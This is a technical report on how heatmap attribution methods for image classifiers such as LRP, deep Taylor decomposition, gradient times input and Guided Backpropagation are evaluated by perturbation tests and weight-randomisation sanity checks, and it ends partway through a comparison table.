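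Someone who reads a heatmap to learn what the classifier relied on expects that removing the bright regions will affect the classification, so a removal test is appropriate for that use. Sensitivity analysis lost the comparison on CaffeNet, which is a good reason not to read its maps that way, though it doesn't justify discarding gradients altogether. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) used a different perturbation measure to rank 16 kinds of map over 15 pairings of data set and network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, came first in almost all of them.

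## What the mathematics of relevance propagation guarantees

LRP's developers have given two mathematical reasons to trust its maps, but neither guarantees that a map is faithful. The first is that the relevance scores add up to the network's output, though on CaffeNet the LRP variants that conserved relevance best were not the ones that lowered the class score fastest. The second is that a Taylor expansion justifies the rules for distributing the scores. Other researchers have proved that in many networks the simplest LRP rule produces the same map as gradient times input, a method the CaffeNet comparison left out.

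### Conservation leaves almost everything open

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) calls a method conservative if its pixel scores sum to the classifier's output for every image, positive if no score is below zero, and consistent if both conditions hold. The paper then describes two consistent methods that explain nothing. One divides the output equally among all pixels, and the other assigns the whole output to the first pixel.

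Conservation is a single equation, and GoogLeNet's input has 150,528 numbers, so all but one of the scores can take any value as long as the last one makes up the difference. In the two-input network, where the output at (2, 1) is 2, every map $(t,\ 2-t)$ conserves relevance. Removing $x_2$ lowers the output more than removing $x_1$, so $x_2$ should get the higher score, but it does so only when $t$ is below 1.

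Requiring conservation at every layer does little to ensure a meaningful map. A rule that divided each unit's relevance equally among the units feeding it would meet the requirement, but its map would depend only on the network's wiring and the size of the score, not on anything the network had learned. Montavon and colleagues accept that no explicit list of properties can single out a meaningful map, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply what the list leaves out.

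### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The proof works down from the output one layer at a time. Suppose that the relevance of every unit $k$ in some layer is its activation multiplied by a number $g_k$, so that $R_k = a_k g_k$. This is true at the top, where the output unit has relevance $f$ and $g = 1$. LRP-0 then gives a unit $j$ in the layer below

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k g_k = a_j \sum_k \frac{a_k}{z_k}\, w_{jk}\, g_k$$

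For a ReLU unit, the ratio $a_k / z_k$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The derivative of the ReLU takes the same two values. The relevance of unit $j$ is therefore again its activation times a number, namely

$$g_j = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\, g_k$$

This is the chain rule for $\partial f / \partial a_j$, and it starts from the same value of 1 at the output. So $g_j$ is the derivative at every layer, and at the pixels

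$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the two-input network, $g$ is 1 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$, so the two paths from $x_1$ cancel and the map is again (0, 2).

Max-pooling fits the proof if LRP sends all the relevance to the largest activation in each window, because the derivative also passes only through that activation. Sharing the relevance in proportion to the activations, which some of LRP's developers prefer, breaks the equivalence. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so it needs no special treatment.

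In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) prove that, for any activation function, LRP-epsilon with a negligible $\varepsilon$ equals the input times a modified gradient. The modified gradient replaces the activation function's slope with the ratio of a unit's output to its input. They credit the ReLU case to two 2016 papers, including *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. For the S-shaped tanh function, the ratio is the average slope between zero and the unit's input. For the sigmoid, whose value at zero is 0.5, the ratio grows without limit as the unit's input approaches zero, and LRP-epsilon concentrated relevance on a few pixels.

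### Biases, epsilon and GoogLeNet's normalisation layers

With biases, LRP-0 can in general either conserve relevance or equal gradient times input, but not both. The proof of equivalence still holds if $z_k$ includes the biases, but the map then no longer sums to the output, because part of the relevance is assigned to the biases. Leaving the biases out of the denominator restores the total by rescaling each unit's relevance. In a deep network the scaling factor differs from unit to unit, so the map no longer equals gradient times input and can rank the pixels differently.

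The stabiliser changes the slope of every active unit from 1 to $z_k / (z_k + \varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the slopes of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0.97 and 0.91, so the two paths from $x_1$ no longer cancel, and $x_1$ gets its small score of 0.11. With $\varepsilon = 100$, a unit with a total of 100 passes on only half its relevance, and one with a total of 1 passes on about 1%. On CaffeNet, LRP did much better with this setting than with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which brings it far closer to gradient times input. The equivalence therefore does not imply that gradient times input would have matched LRP's best result on CaffeNet.

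GoogLeNet's local response normalisation breaks the equivalence in another way. If LRP passes relevance straight through such a layer, it treats the divisor as a fixed number, whereas the derivative also takes account of the divisor changing with the activations. Take two activations, 2 and 1, and suppose that the output is the first one after normalisation:

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{1 + x_1^2 + x_2^2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.82$$

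Passing relevance straight through gives the scores (0.82, 0), while gradient times input gives (0.27, −0.14). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.82, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 0.08. Passing relevance straight through therefore gives $x_1$ exactly the right score, but it gives $x_2$ a score of zero even though $x_2$ lowers the output. Gradient times input gets both signs right, but its score for $x_1$ is only about a third of the actual effect.

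Both normalisation layers come before GoogLeNet's first Inception module. From that module upwards, LRP-0 still equals activation times gradient, given the bias and pooling rules above. The two methods can therefore differ only in the first few convolutions. Inception v3 instead uses batch normalisation, which can be merged into the weights and biases, so the proof still holds.

### Sensitivity-n

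Ancona and colleagues also proposed a property that links scores to causal effects more tightly than conservation does. A map satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of $n$ inputs, the scores of the set add up to the fall in the output when zeros replace all of them:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_S = 0) \qquad \text{for every set } S \text{ of } n \text{ inputs}$$

With $n = 1$, each score must equal the causal importance of its input, measured by replacing that input with zero. With $n$ equal to the number of inputs, the property constrains only the sum of the scores, and it reduces to conservation if the output for an all-zero input is zero. No map of the two-input network can satisfy the property for both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$, because the network's removal effects sum to 3 and its output is 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study satisfy the property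 for every $n$ only if the model is linear, in which case all the methods agree.

For other models they measured how close each method comes. For a given $n$, they drew 100 random sets of inputs per image, and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the change in the output. They averaged it over 1,000 examples from each data set and raised $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the inputs. The test covered small networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and film reviews, as well as Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The methods were gradient times input, LRP-epsilon and three others:

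- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, here zero, to the image, and multiplies it by the difference between the two.
- DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, much as LRP passes back relevance.
- Occlusion sets one input to zero at a time and records the fall in the output.

Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important inputs, as expected, because it satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. Its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew, and the authors recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effect of many inputs. LRP-epsilon and gradient times input gave the same maps wherever all the activation functions were ReLUs, as the theorem implies, but the theorem does not guarantee that either map is accurate. On Inception v3, every gradient-based method, including LRP-epsilon, was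 poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

Sensitivity-n improves on AOPC by taking account of the size and sign of the scores and by not using the map to choose which pixels to remove. But adding the same constant to every score shifts all the sums for a given $n$ equally and leaves the correlation unchanged, so the experiment does not test for conservation. It also sets random pixels to zero, which for Inception v3 produces grey speckle that photographs do not contain.

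### What is left of the contrast with gradients

Samek and colleagues presented their 2017 study as a comparison of LRP with sensitivity analysis, the gradient method. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 differs from sensitivity analysis only in that it keeps the sign of each derivative and multiplies the derivative by the input. Sensitivity analysis therefore shows what would change a score, whereas LRP-0 and gradient times input both show what makes it up. This distinction does not separate LRP from gradient-based methods in general.

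The multiplication can also make a map look better than it is. Ancona and colleagues note that it often sharpens maps, and that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph.

LRP-0 also has the same jumps as the gradient in ReLU networks. The equivalence proof does not cover the z-plus rule, the other alpha-beta rules, or LRP-epsilon with a large stabiliser. An argument that LRP improves on gradients has to be based on these rules, and for z-plus its developers supplied a derivation.

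### Deep Taylor decomposition

A Taylor expansion estimates a function at one point from its value and slopes at another. Montavon and colleagues expand the class score around a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which the score is zero:

$$f(x) = 0 + \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. In one illustration, the image shows a building, and the root point is the same image with the building blurred. The two images differ only in the building, so the trees and sky around it get no relevance. Finding such a point for a real network requires a slow search that may fail, and the higher-order terms can account for much of the score. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time, starting from the output.

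The z-plus rule follows from a particular choice of root point. Suppose that a unit's inputs $a_j$ are never negative, that its bias is zero or negative, and that its relevance is proportional to its activation, $R_k = m_k a_k$, with $m_k$ constant. Now shrink every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction $t$ and leave the other inputs alone. If $P_k$ is the sum of the positive contributions, the unit's total falls from $z_k$ to $z_k - tP_k$, and it reaches zero at $t = z_k / P_k$. That point is the root. Each input with a positive weight has moved by $t a_j$, and the slope is $m_k w_{jk}$, so its share is

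$$m_k w_{jk} \cdot \frac{z_k}{P_k}\, a_j = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{P_k}\, R_k$$

This is the z-plus rule. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short workshop paper, states the same conditions on the inputs and the bias.

Taylor's theorem does not require that root. Unit $h_2$ of the two-input network computes $x_1 - x_2$, which is 1 at (2, 1). Either lowering $x_1$ to 1 or raising $x_2$ to 2 brings it to zero. The first root gives all the unit's relevance to $x_1$, the second gives it all to $x_2$, and the nearest root, (1.5, 1.5), splits it equally. Z-plus always uses the first kind of root. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* links each rule for choosing a root to a different assumption about how the data arise, so choosing a root means making an assumption about the data.

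The assumption that $m_k$ is constant matters as much, because it explains why z-plus ranks the inputs of the small network backwards. At the top, z-plus gives $h_1$ the whole output, so the relevance of $h_1$ is $f$ itself, which equals $2x_2$ near (2, 1). An exact expansion would give all of this relevance to $x_2$. The rule instead treats the relevance as $⅔h_1$, or $⅔(x_1 + x_2)$, and gives $x_1$ the larger share. Montavon and colleagues argue that $m_k$ depends only weakly on the activations. That is more plausible in a large network, where each denominator sums over many units, but it is an approximation and not part of the theorem.

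"Explaining Nonlinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" proves that the z-plus rule is consistent for networks with one hidden layer, meaning that the pixel scores sum to the output and none are negative. The multi-layer version is also consistent if the biases are not positive. But dividing the output equally among all pixels is consistent too. The paper's quantitative tests confirmed these two properties on pairs of handwritten digits, but did not remove pixels to see how the output changed.

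### The maps for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet

Montavon and colleagues then applied the method to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. They used z-plus in every convolutional and dense layer except the first, because pixel values can be negative once the mean is subtracted. For the first layer they derived a variant that searches for a root by moving each pixel towards its lowest or highest allowed value, depending on the sign of its weight. Positive biases, which the theory excludes, absorbed part of the relevance, so the pixel scores need not sum to the class score. The relevance bypassed the normalisation layers.

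The relevance maps cover the whole object in most of the eight main photographs, including both frogs in one and both stupas in another, whereas sensitivity analysis concentrates on a few pixels. The shark's dorsal fin and the motorcycle's wheels stand out. For the overlapping sheep and for a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance falls on the background. The authors attribute this to the scene confusing the network.

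They also judge GoogLeNet's maps to be better than CaffeNet's, with more heat on the "truly relevant parts" of the image. They judged this by eye, and did not replace those parts to test whether GoogLeNet's score depended on them more.

The maps for the two networks look very similar, which the authors take as a sign that the method works on different architectures. The similarity could also mean that the method is insensitive to most differences between the networks. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that maps from many such methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, do not depend on the weights of the later layers.

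### Root points that justify any map

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) looked for the cause of that behaviour in the theory. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each region. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. In the two-input network, the region around (2, 1) contains all points where $x_1 > |x_2|$.

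Their first proposition is that expanding layer by layer cannot enlarge the region from which the root may come. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each region in a deep network may be tiny. A photograph with the building blurred out is unlikely to be in the same region as the original, and if it isn't, the theorem does not support the intuition behind the method.

What the recursion produces inside the region depends on how the root point behaves when the input changes slightly. If the roots stay fixed, then differentiating a relevance at one layer just passes the ordinary gradient down to the next. The second proposition states the result, apart from a term for the relevance at the root:

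$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

Here $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. When the root is zero, the formula becomes gradient times input, the kind of map that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

If the roots move with the input, the product rule adds a term containing the derivative of the root point. According to the third proposition, this term can produce almost any map, since the theory does not limit how the root moves. In the two-input network, for example, let the root of the output layer be the point where both hidden units equal $(h_1 + h_2)/4$. At the input (2, 1) this is (1, 1), the same root that z-plus uses. As functions of the inputs, the relevance of $h_1$ is then $x_2 + x_1/2$ and that of $h_2$ is $x_2 - x_1/2$.

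- Expanding the relevance of $h_1$ around the root (1, −0.5) gives the scores (0.5, 1.5).
- Expanding the relevance of $h_2$ around the root (5, 2.5) gives the scores (1.5, −1.5).

Together they produce the map (2, 0). This map conserves relevance, and every root lies in the right region, yet it assigns the whole output to $x_1$, although the output there is $2x_2$. Choosing other roots on the same two lines can produce any other map that sums to 2.

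Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the roots of the standard rules fall. They built an untrained network of three ReLU layers, with ten inputs, ten units per layer, random weights and non-positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points. The gradients must be equal if the points share a region, but none of the rules tested reached the required 100%. The gamma rule favours positive contributions and approaches z-plus as $\gamma$ grows. With $\gamma = 1$, the gradients matched in 38.70% of cases. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output.

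Sixt and Landgraf used a small random network only to refute a general guarantee, and it is enough for that. Their result does not show how often roots fall outside the region in a trained GoogLeNet. They expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions, but they did not measure this. When a root is in the wrong region, Taylor's theorem gives no reason to trust the resulting map, though the map could still be faithful.

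The theorem had been used as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by Wojciech Samek, that credits LRP with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". By then, LRP's developers had moved away from using z-plus in every layer. In their 2019 guidance, they combine LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and the gamma rule in different layers, and advise users to inspect the layers and ask the person reading the map which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. This is reasonable advice for making maps readable, but it means choosing rules by how people respond to the map rather than by how the network's output changes when the pixels change.

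## Randomising the weights of Inception v3

A relevance map of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. If the map stays the same when random numbers replace the learned weights, it cannot be describing the classifier, however convincing it looks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests based on this idea. The tests require neither a theory of relevance nor a choice of replacement pixels. They also started a long dispute, because LRP does badly on them but beats gradient methods in tests that degrade parts of the image.

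### Random weights and random labels

The weight test compares two maps of the same photograph, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights. In cascading randomisation, the researchers re-initialise the layer that produces the logits, then also the layer below it, and continue down until every layer has been re-initialised. In independent randomisation, they re-initialise only one layer and leave the others as trained, to show which layers' weights a map depends on.

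They mainly tested Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 steps by redrawing filter weights, biases and batch normalisation variables. They repeated the test on a small convolutional network and a network with only dense layers, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights, then trained a new copy of the network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only have memorised its examples, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot reflect any real relationship between images and labels. The researchers ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so we can't draw conclusions about Inception v3 from it.

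The researchers compared the maps visually and with four measures of similarity. The first two, Spearman rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. The fourth is the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

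This test includes two methods not covered earlier in this report, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation passes the gradient down to the pixels but also sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU, which combines the ReLU rules of the ordinary gradient and deconvolution.

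On Inception v3, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, however much of the network was random. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how similarity was measured. In the maps of a junco, the shape of the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the measures that ignore sign, along with SSIM and HOG, showed that the maps still resembled the originals. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

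The label test gave similar results. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The gradient times input map changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake it for a legitimate map even though the network had memorised its labels.

In 2020 Sixt and colleagues confirmed an implementation bug behind the Guided Backpropagation results, so the finding of no change at all is unreliable. But the method's poor ranking does not depend on that code alone. Binder, Weber and colleagues ran the weight test on three other networks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), and Guided Backpropagation again did worse than the gradient methods.

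The main experiments did not include LRP. An appendix figure includes LRP-epsilon, but only on MNIST. For Inception v3, the closest evidence is the result for gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network under the bias and pooling rules given earlier. The experiments include no comparable substitute for the z-plus rule or for composite LRP, which uses different rules in different layers.

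### Why a random network still outlines the bird

A small network shows how outlines can appear without training. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the derivative of the total with respect to that pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, the same positions are active around every pixel, so neighbouring pixels have the same derivative. The pattern of active positions changes at an edge, which changes the derivative, so even a random filter produces outlines. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in stacked layers, and note that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces pictures strikingly like some of the maps.

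Another reason gradient times input resembles the photograph is that the photograph is one of its factors. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured this effect on an Inception network by computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. During cascading randomisation, SSIM was about half as high without the multiplication as with it. They advise users to compare the two versions of a map to see how much of its structure comes from the image.

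### The dispute over signs

The claim that random and trained networks produce similar maps first appeared in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the similarity came from how Adebayo and colleagues had processed the maps. Their reply covers only integrated gradients on MNIST.

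Almost 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero whatever the network's weights, so any two maps of the same image agree on most pixels. Even two random positive vectors that share zeros in only half their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly therefore left out the black pixels, and the correlation dropped sharply once they randomised the output layer.

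The multiplication by the input also explains why the correlation levelled off at about 0.4 instead of falling to zero. After randomisation, a map is roughly the image times a random vector, and two such products have an average correlation of 0.42 when their signs are removed. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even on the original measure. In coloured maps that showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 switched sign as the weights changed.

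*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addressed the objection by reporting rank correlations both with and without the signs of the scores. Many heatmaps show only the size of the scores, and a reader of such a map for Inception v3 would have trouble telling a trained network from a partly random one. A reader who sees the signs can tell them apart, but Ancona and colleagues found the signs of gradient times input and integrated gradients unreliable on this network. The signs that let these two methods pass the weight test are therefore often wrong.

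### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained one does. The heatmaps for both networks would then correctly highlight it. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, which raises the same difficulty. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

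They designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random network. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to a digit and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. For natural images, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network, which reached an accuracy of about 77%.

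Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on all these tasks. Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained ResNet-18 highlighted the espresso, while those for a random network covered both photographs. These are example maps without similarity scores, but they are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs, where an unchanged map may be right for both networks or may depend only on the image, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

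Whether a method passes also depends on the network and the kind of data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), a smoothed version of Guided Backpropagation failed on one detector, but its heatmaps turned to noise on another, EfficientDet-D0. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated gradients changed readily on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge film reviews, even when the gradients were multiplied by the input. A word's score there is a sum over many input numbers, so positive and negative terms can cancel and leave little trace of the input.

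### LRP loses one test and wins another

*Shortcomings*, co-written by several of LRP's developers, compared the weight test with an occlusion test on the same three networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. It averaged the results of both tests over the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, 8 or 15 pixels wide, one after another with patches from a blurred copy, and tracked the class's softmax probability. The procedure resembles the AOPC test on CaffeNet, but uses blur instead of noise.

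The two tests ranked the methods differently. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the weights were randomised. In the occlusion test, occluding the regions marked by the first group lowered the class probability substantially more. One of the LRP rules was an alpha-beta rule that set $\beta$ for each unit according to its balance of positive and negative contributions.

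Using blur as the replacement may have helped the methods that scored best. Blurring changes an image mainly where it has fine detail, so a map that marks edges will pick regions that blurring changes a lot. An untrained edge detector might do well for the same reason, but the comparison did not include one. Blur cannot fully explain LRP's result, though, because LRP also beat sensitivity analysis on CaffeNet when the replacement was noise.

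Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test is unsuitable for ranking heatmap methods, because its similarity measures give noisy maps better scores and because a faithful map should often stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised.

### Why pure noise gets an excellent score

For one patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

$$\frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}_{AB}}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

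where $m$ is the mean score in the patch, $v$ the variance, $\mathrm{cov}_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. In the weight test a low SSIM counts as good, since it means that the map changed. Now suppose that a method ignores both the network and the photograph and fills each map with fresh random numbers. The covariance is then zero on average, and the size of SSIM is at most about

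$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

With $C_2 = 0.0009$, a usual value for scores between 0 and 1, and a variance of 0.05 in each patch, this is 0.009, so a worthless method gets an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues prove that no method with the same patch means and variances can have a lower expected size of SSIM unless its two maps are negatively correlated. They prove similar results for Spearman correlation and squared error, so changing the measure does not easily solve the problem.

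To check that high similarity scores were meaningful, Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of random maps and found an average SSIM of 0.00023 for normally distributed noise. Because random maps score so low, a high score is informative, but a low score is no evidence that a map is good.

The gradient gives the same map each time for the same network and image, but in deep ReLU networks it varies so quickly from one input to the next that its statistics resemble noise. Part of its advantage in the weight test could therefore come from this roughness. The test cannot distinguish a map that changes because it reflects what the network computes from one that changes because it is erratic.

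### What remains when the upper layers are random

Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake surface, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever the weights above them. A faithful map must therefore give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps similar.

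Binder and colleagues showed this on VGG-16, a network without parallel branches. They kept the weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and made heatmaps with composite LRP. Facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish stood out both before and after randomisation, while lake, grass and skin stayed dim. A map of the layer-12 activations showed much of the same pattern, which suggests that the pattern came from the retained layers.

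In ResNets, even the output can survive. These networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the weighted layers and add them back in further up. Near a given input, one can approximate the network as

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the randomised weights and $B$ for the part that bypasses them. When the researchers randomised one late convolution of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed strongly correlated with their old values on the three images they show. LRP allowed them to split the map into the relevance that had come through the skip connection and the relevance that had come through the weights. Only the latter changed much, and it was the weaker part. A method that produced a completely different map here would have been wrong about a network that still did nearly the same thing. Inception v3 has no skip connections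 of this kind, so this argument doesn't explain the results of 2018.

The remaining argument applies to any ReLU network. Consider one unit just above the last trained layer, with new random weights. Some of its inputs are strongly active and others weakly. Their contributions are weight times activation, so a strong input will usually contribute more, whatever the weights happen to be. Theorem 2 of the paper puts a number on this. Let every activation in the set $X_L$ be at least $K$ times as large as every activation in the set $X_S$, let the weights be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and write $L$ and $S$ for the summed contributions of the two sets. Then

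$$P(S \ge L \mid L > 0)\ \le\ \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

The right-hand side is the upper tail of a Cauchy distribution, which is the distribution of the ratio of two such normal sums.

With $K = 10$ and two sets of equal size, so that $\gamma = 1$, the bound is $0.5 - \arctan(10)/\pi \approx 0.032$. When the strong inputs raise the unit's total, the weak ones therefore match or exceed them at most about 3% of the time. The printed theorem gives this value as the bound on the probability of $0 < L \le S$, but the proof bounds the probability of $L \le S$ given $L > 0$. Since $L$ is positive only half the time, the probability of $0 < L \le S$ is at most 0.016. For maps without signs, the relevant event is that the weak inputs have the larger total in absolute size, which has probability at most 0.063. These corrections don't affect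 the argument.

The relative size of the sets matters more. If there are 100 weak inputs for every strong one, $\gamma$ is 10 and the bound rises to 0.25, the same as for two sets whose totals vary equally. Binder and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities from activations in the three trained networks, for example by comparing the top 5% of activations with the bottom half. For that comparison, $\gamma = \sqrt{10}$, and the bound would be 0.10 with $K = 10$. They report rather low probabilities overall.

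A theorem links activations to heatmaps. For gradient times input and the alpha-beta rules, an input with a larger positive contribution to a unit receives at least as much relevance from it. The proof assumes that the inputs feed only that unit, but in a convolutional network each activation feeds many. The theorem therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that bright regions stay bright in a whole network. The plain gradient lacks this property because its score at such a unit depends on the weight, not the activation. This is another reason, besides noise, that it can change more than LRP.

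These arguments are strongest while some trained layers remain. Once every layer is random, no learned features are left, and any resemblance to the original map has to come from the image or the architecture. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should affect the map, but they object to using the amount of change as a measure of quality and would keep the test only as a yes-or-no check. Their 2023 conference version warns more mildly that the test "can be overinterpreted if regarded as a primary criterion".

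### Repaired tests and current practice

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, so that erratic methods lose their advantage. It also randomises from the bottom up, which destroys the trained features at the start. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of the distribution of scores in each map and reports the relative increase after full randomisation:

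$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the fully random network, which should be less orderly.

With smoothing, gradient methods did worse on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, while z-plus and Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This kind of noise therefore explains a small part of the differences. The entropy version changed the rankings more, and placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first on every network and data set.

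Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability scores over 16 settings average 0.65 for the entropy version, 0.62 for the smoothed version and 0.61 for the original. The original never came first, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. In some settings, the entropy version ranked LRP-epsilon, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below random scores. It also cannot detect scores swapping places, because entropy depends only on their distribution. If the map of the two-input network changed from (0, 2) to (2, 0), the entropy would stay the same although the ranking had reversed.

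Whether a method passes this test can still depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image network with built-in maps, the maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which alone would suggest a clear failure, but their highest-scoring tenths had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar conflict for SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. With the last three layers of VGG-16 randomised, rank correlation was about 1.00 and HOG similarity about 0.99, but SSIM was between roughly 0.45 and 0.56.

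*Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and instead reports rank correlation and HOG at full randomisation. Full randomisation ensures that no trained features survive, but noise still affects rank correlation, as it does SSIM.

Other recent papers report more of the information needed to interpret the test. *GeoXplain* (2026), on weather models, repeats full randomisation with five random seeds and describes a pass as necessary but not proof of validity. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports the network's accuracy alongside the similarity of the maps. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 1.5% as the rank correlation fell to zero, so the network's behaviour and its explanations both changed. Without the accuracy figure, a reader cannot tell whether an unchanged map missed a change in the network's behaviour or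 correctly showed that the behaviour had barely changed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity to the model.

### What a pass or a failure shows

The two-input network illustrates the logic of a failure. Its output is $h_1 - h_2$, so its top weights are 1 and −1. Suppose a random draw replaces them with 0.5 and −0.1.

| At x = (2, 1) | Top weights 1 and −1 | Top weights 0.5 and −0.1 |
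|---|---|---|
| Fall in f when each input becomes zero | (1, 2) | (0.9, 0.6) |
| LRP-0 | (0, 2) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| z-plus rule | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.93, 0.47) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

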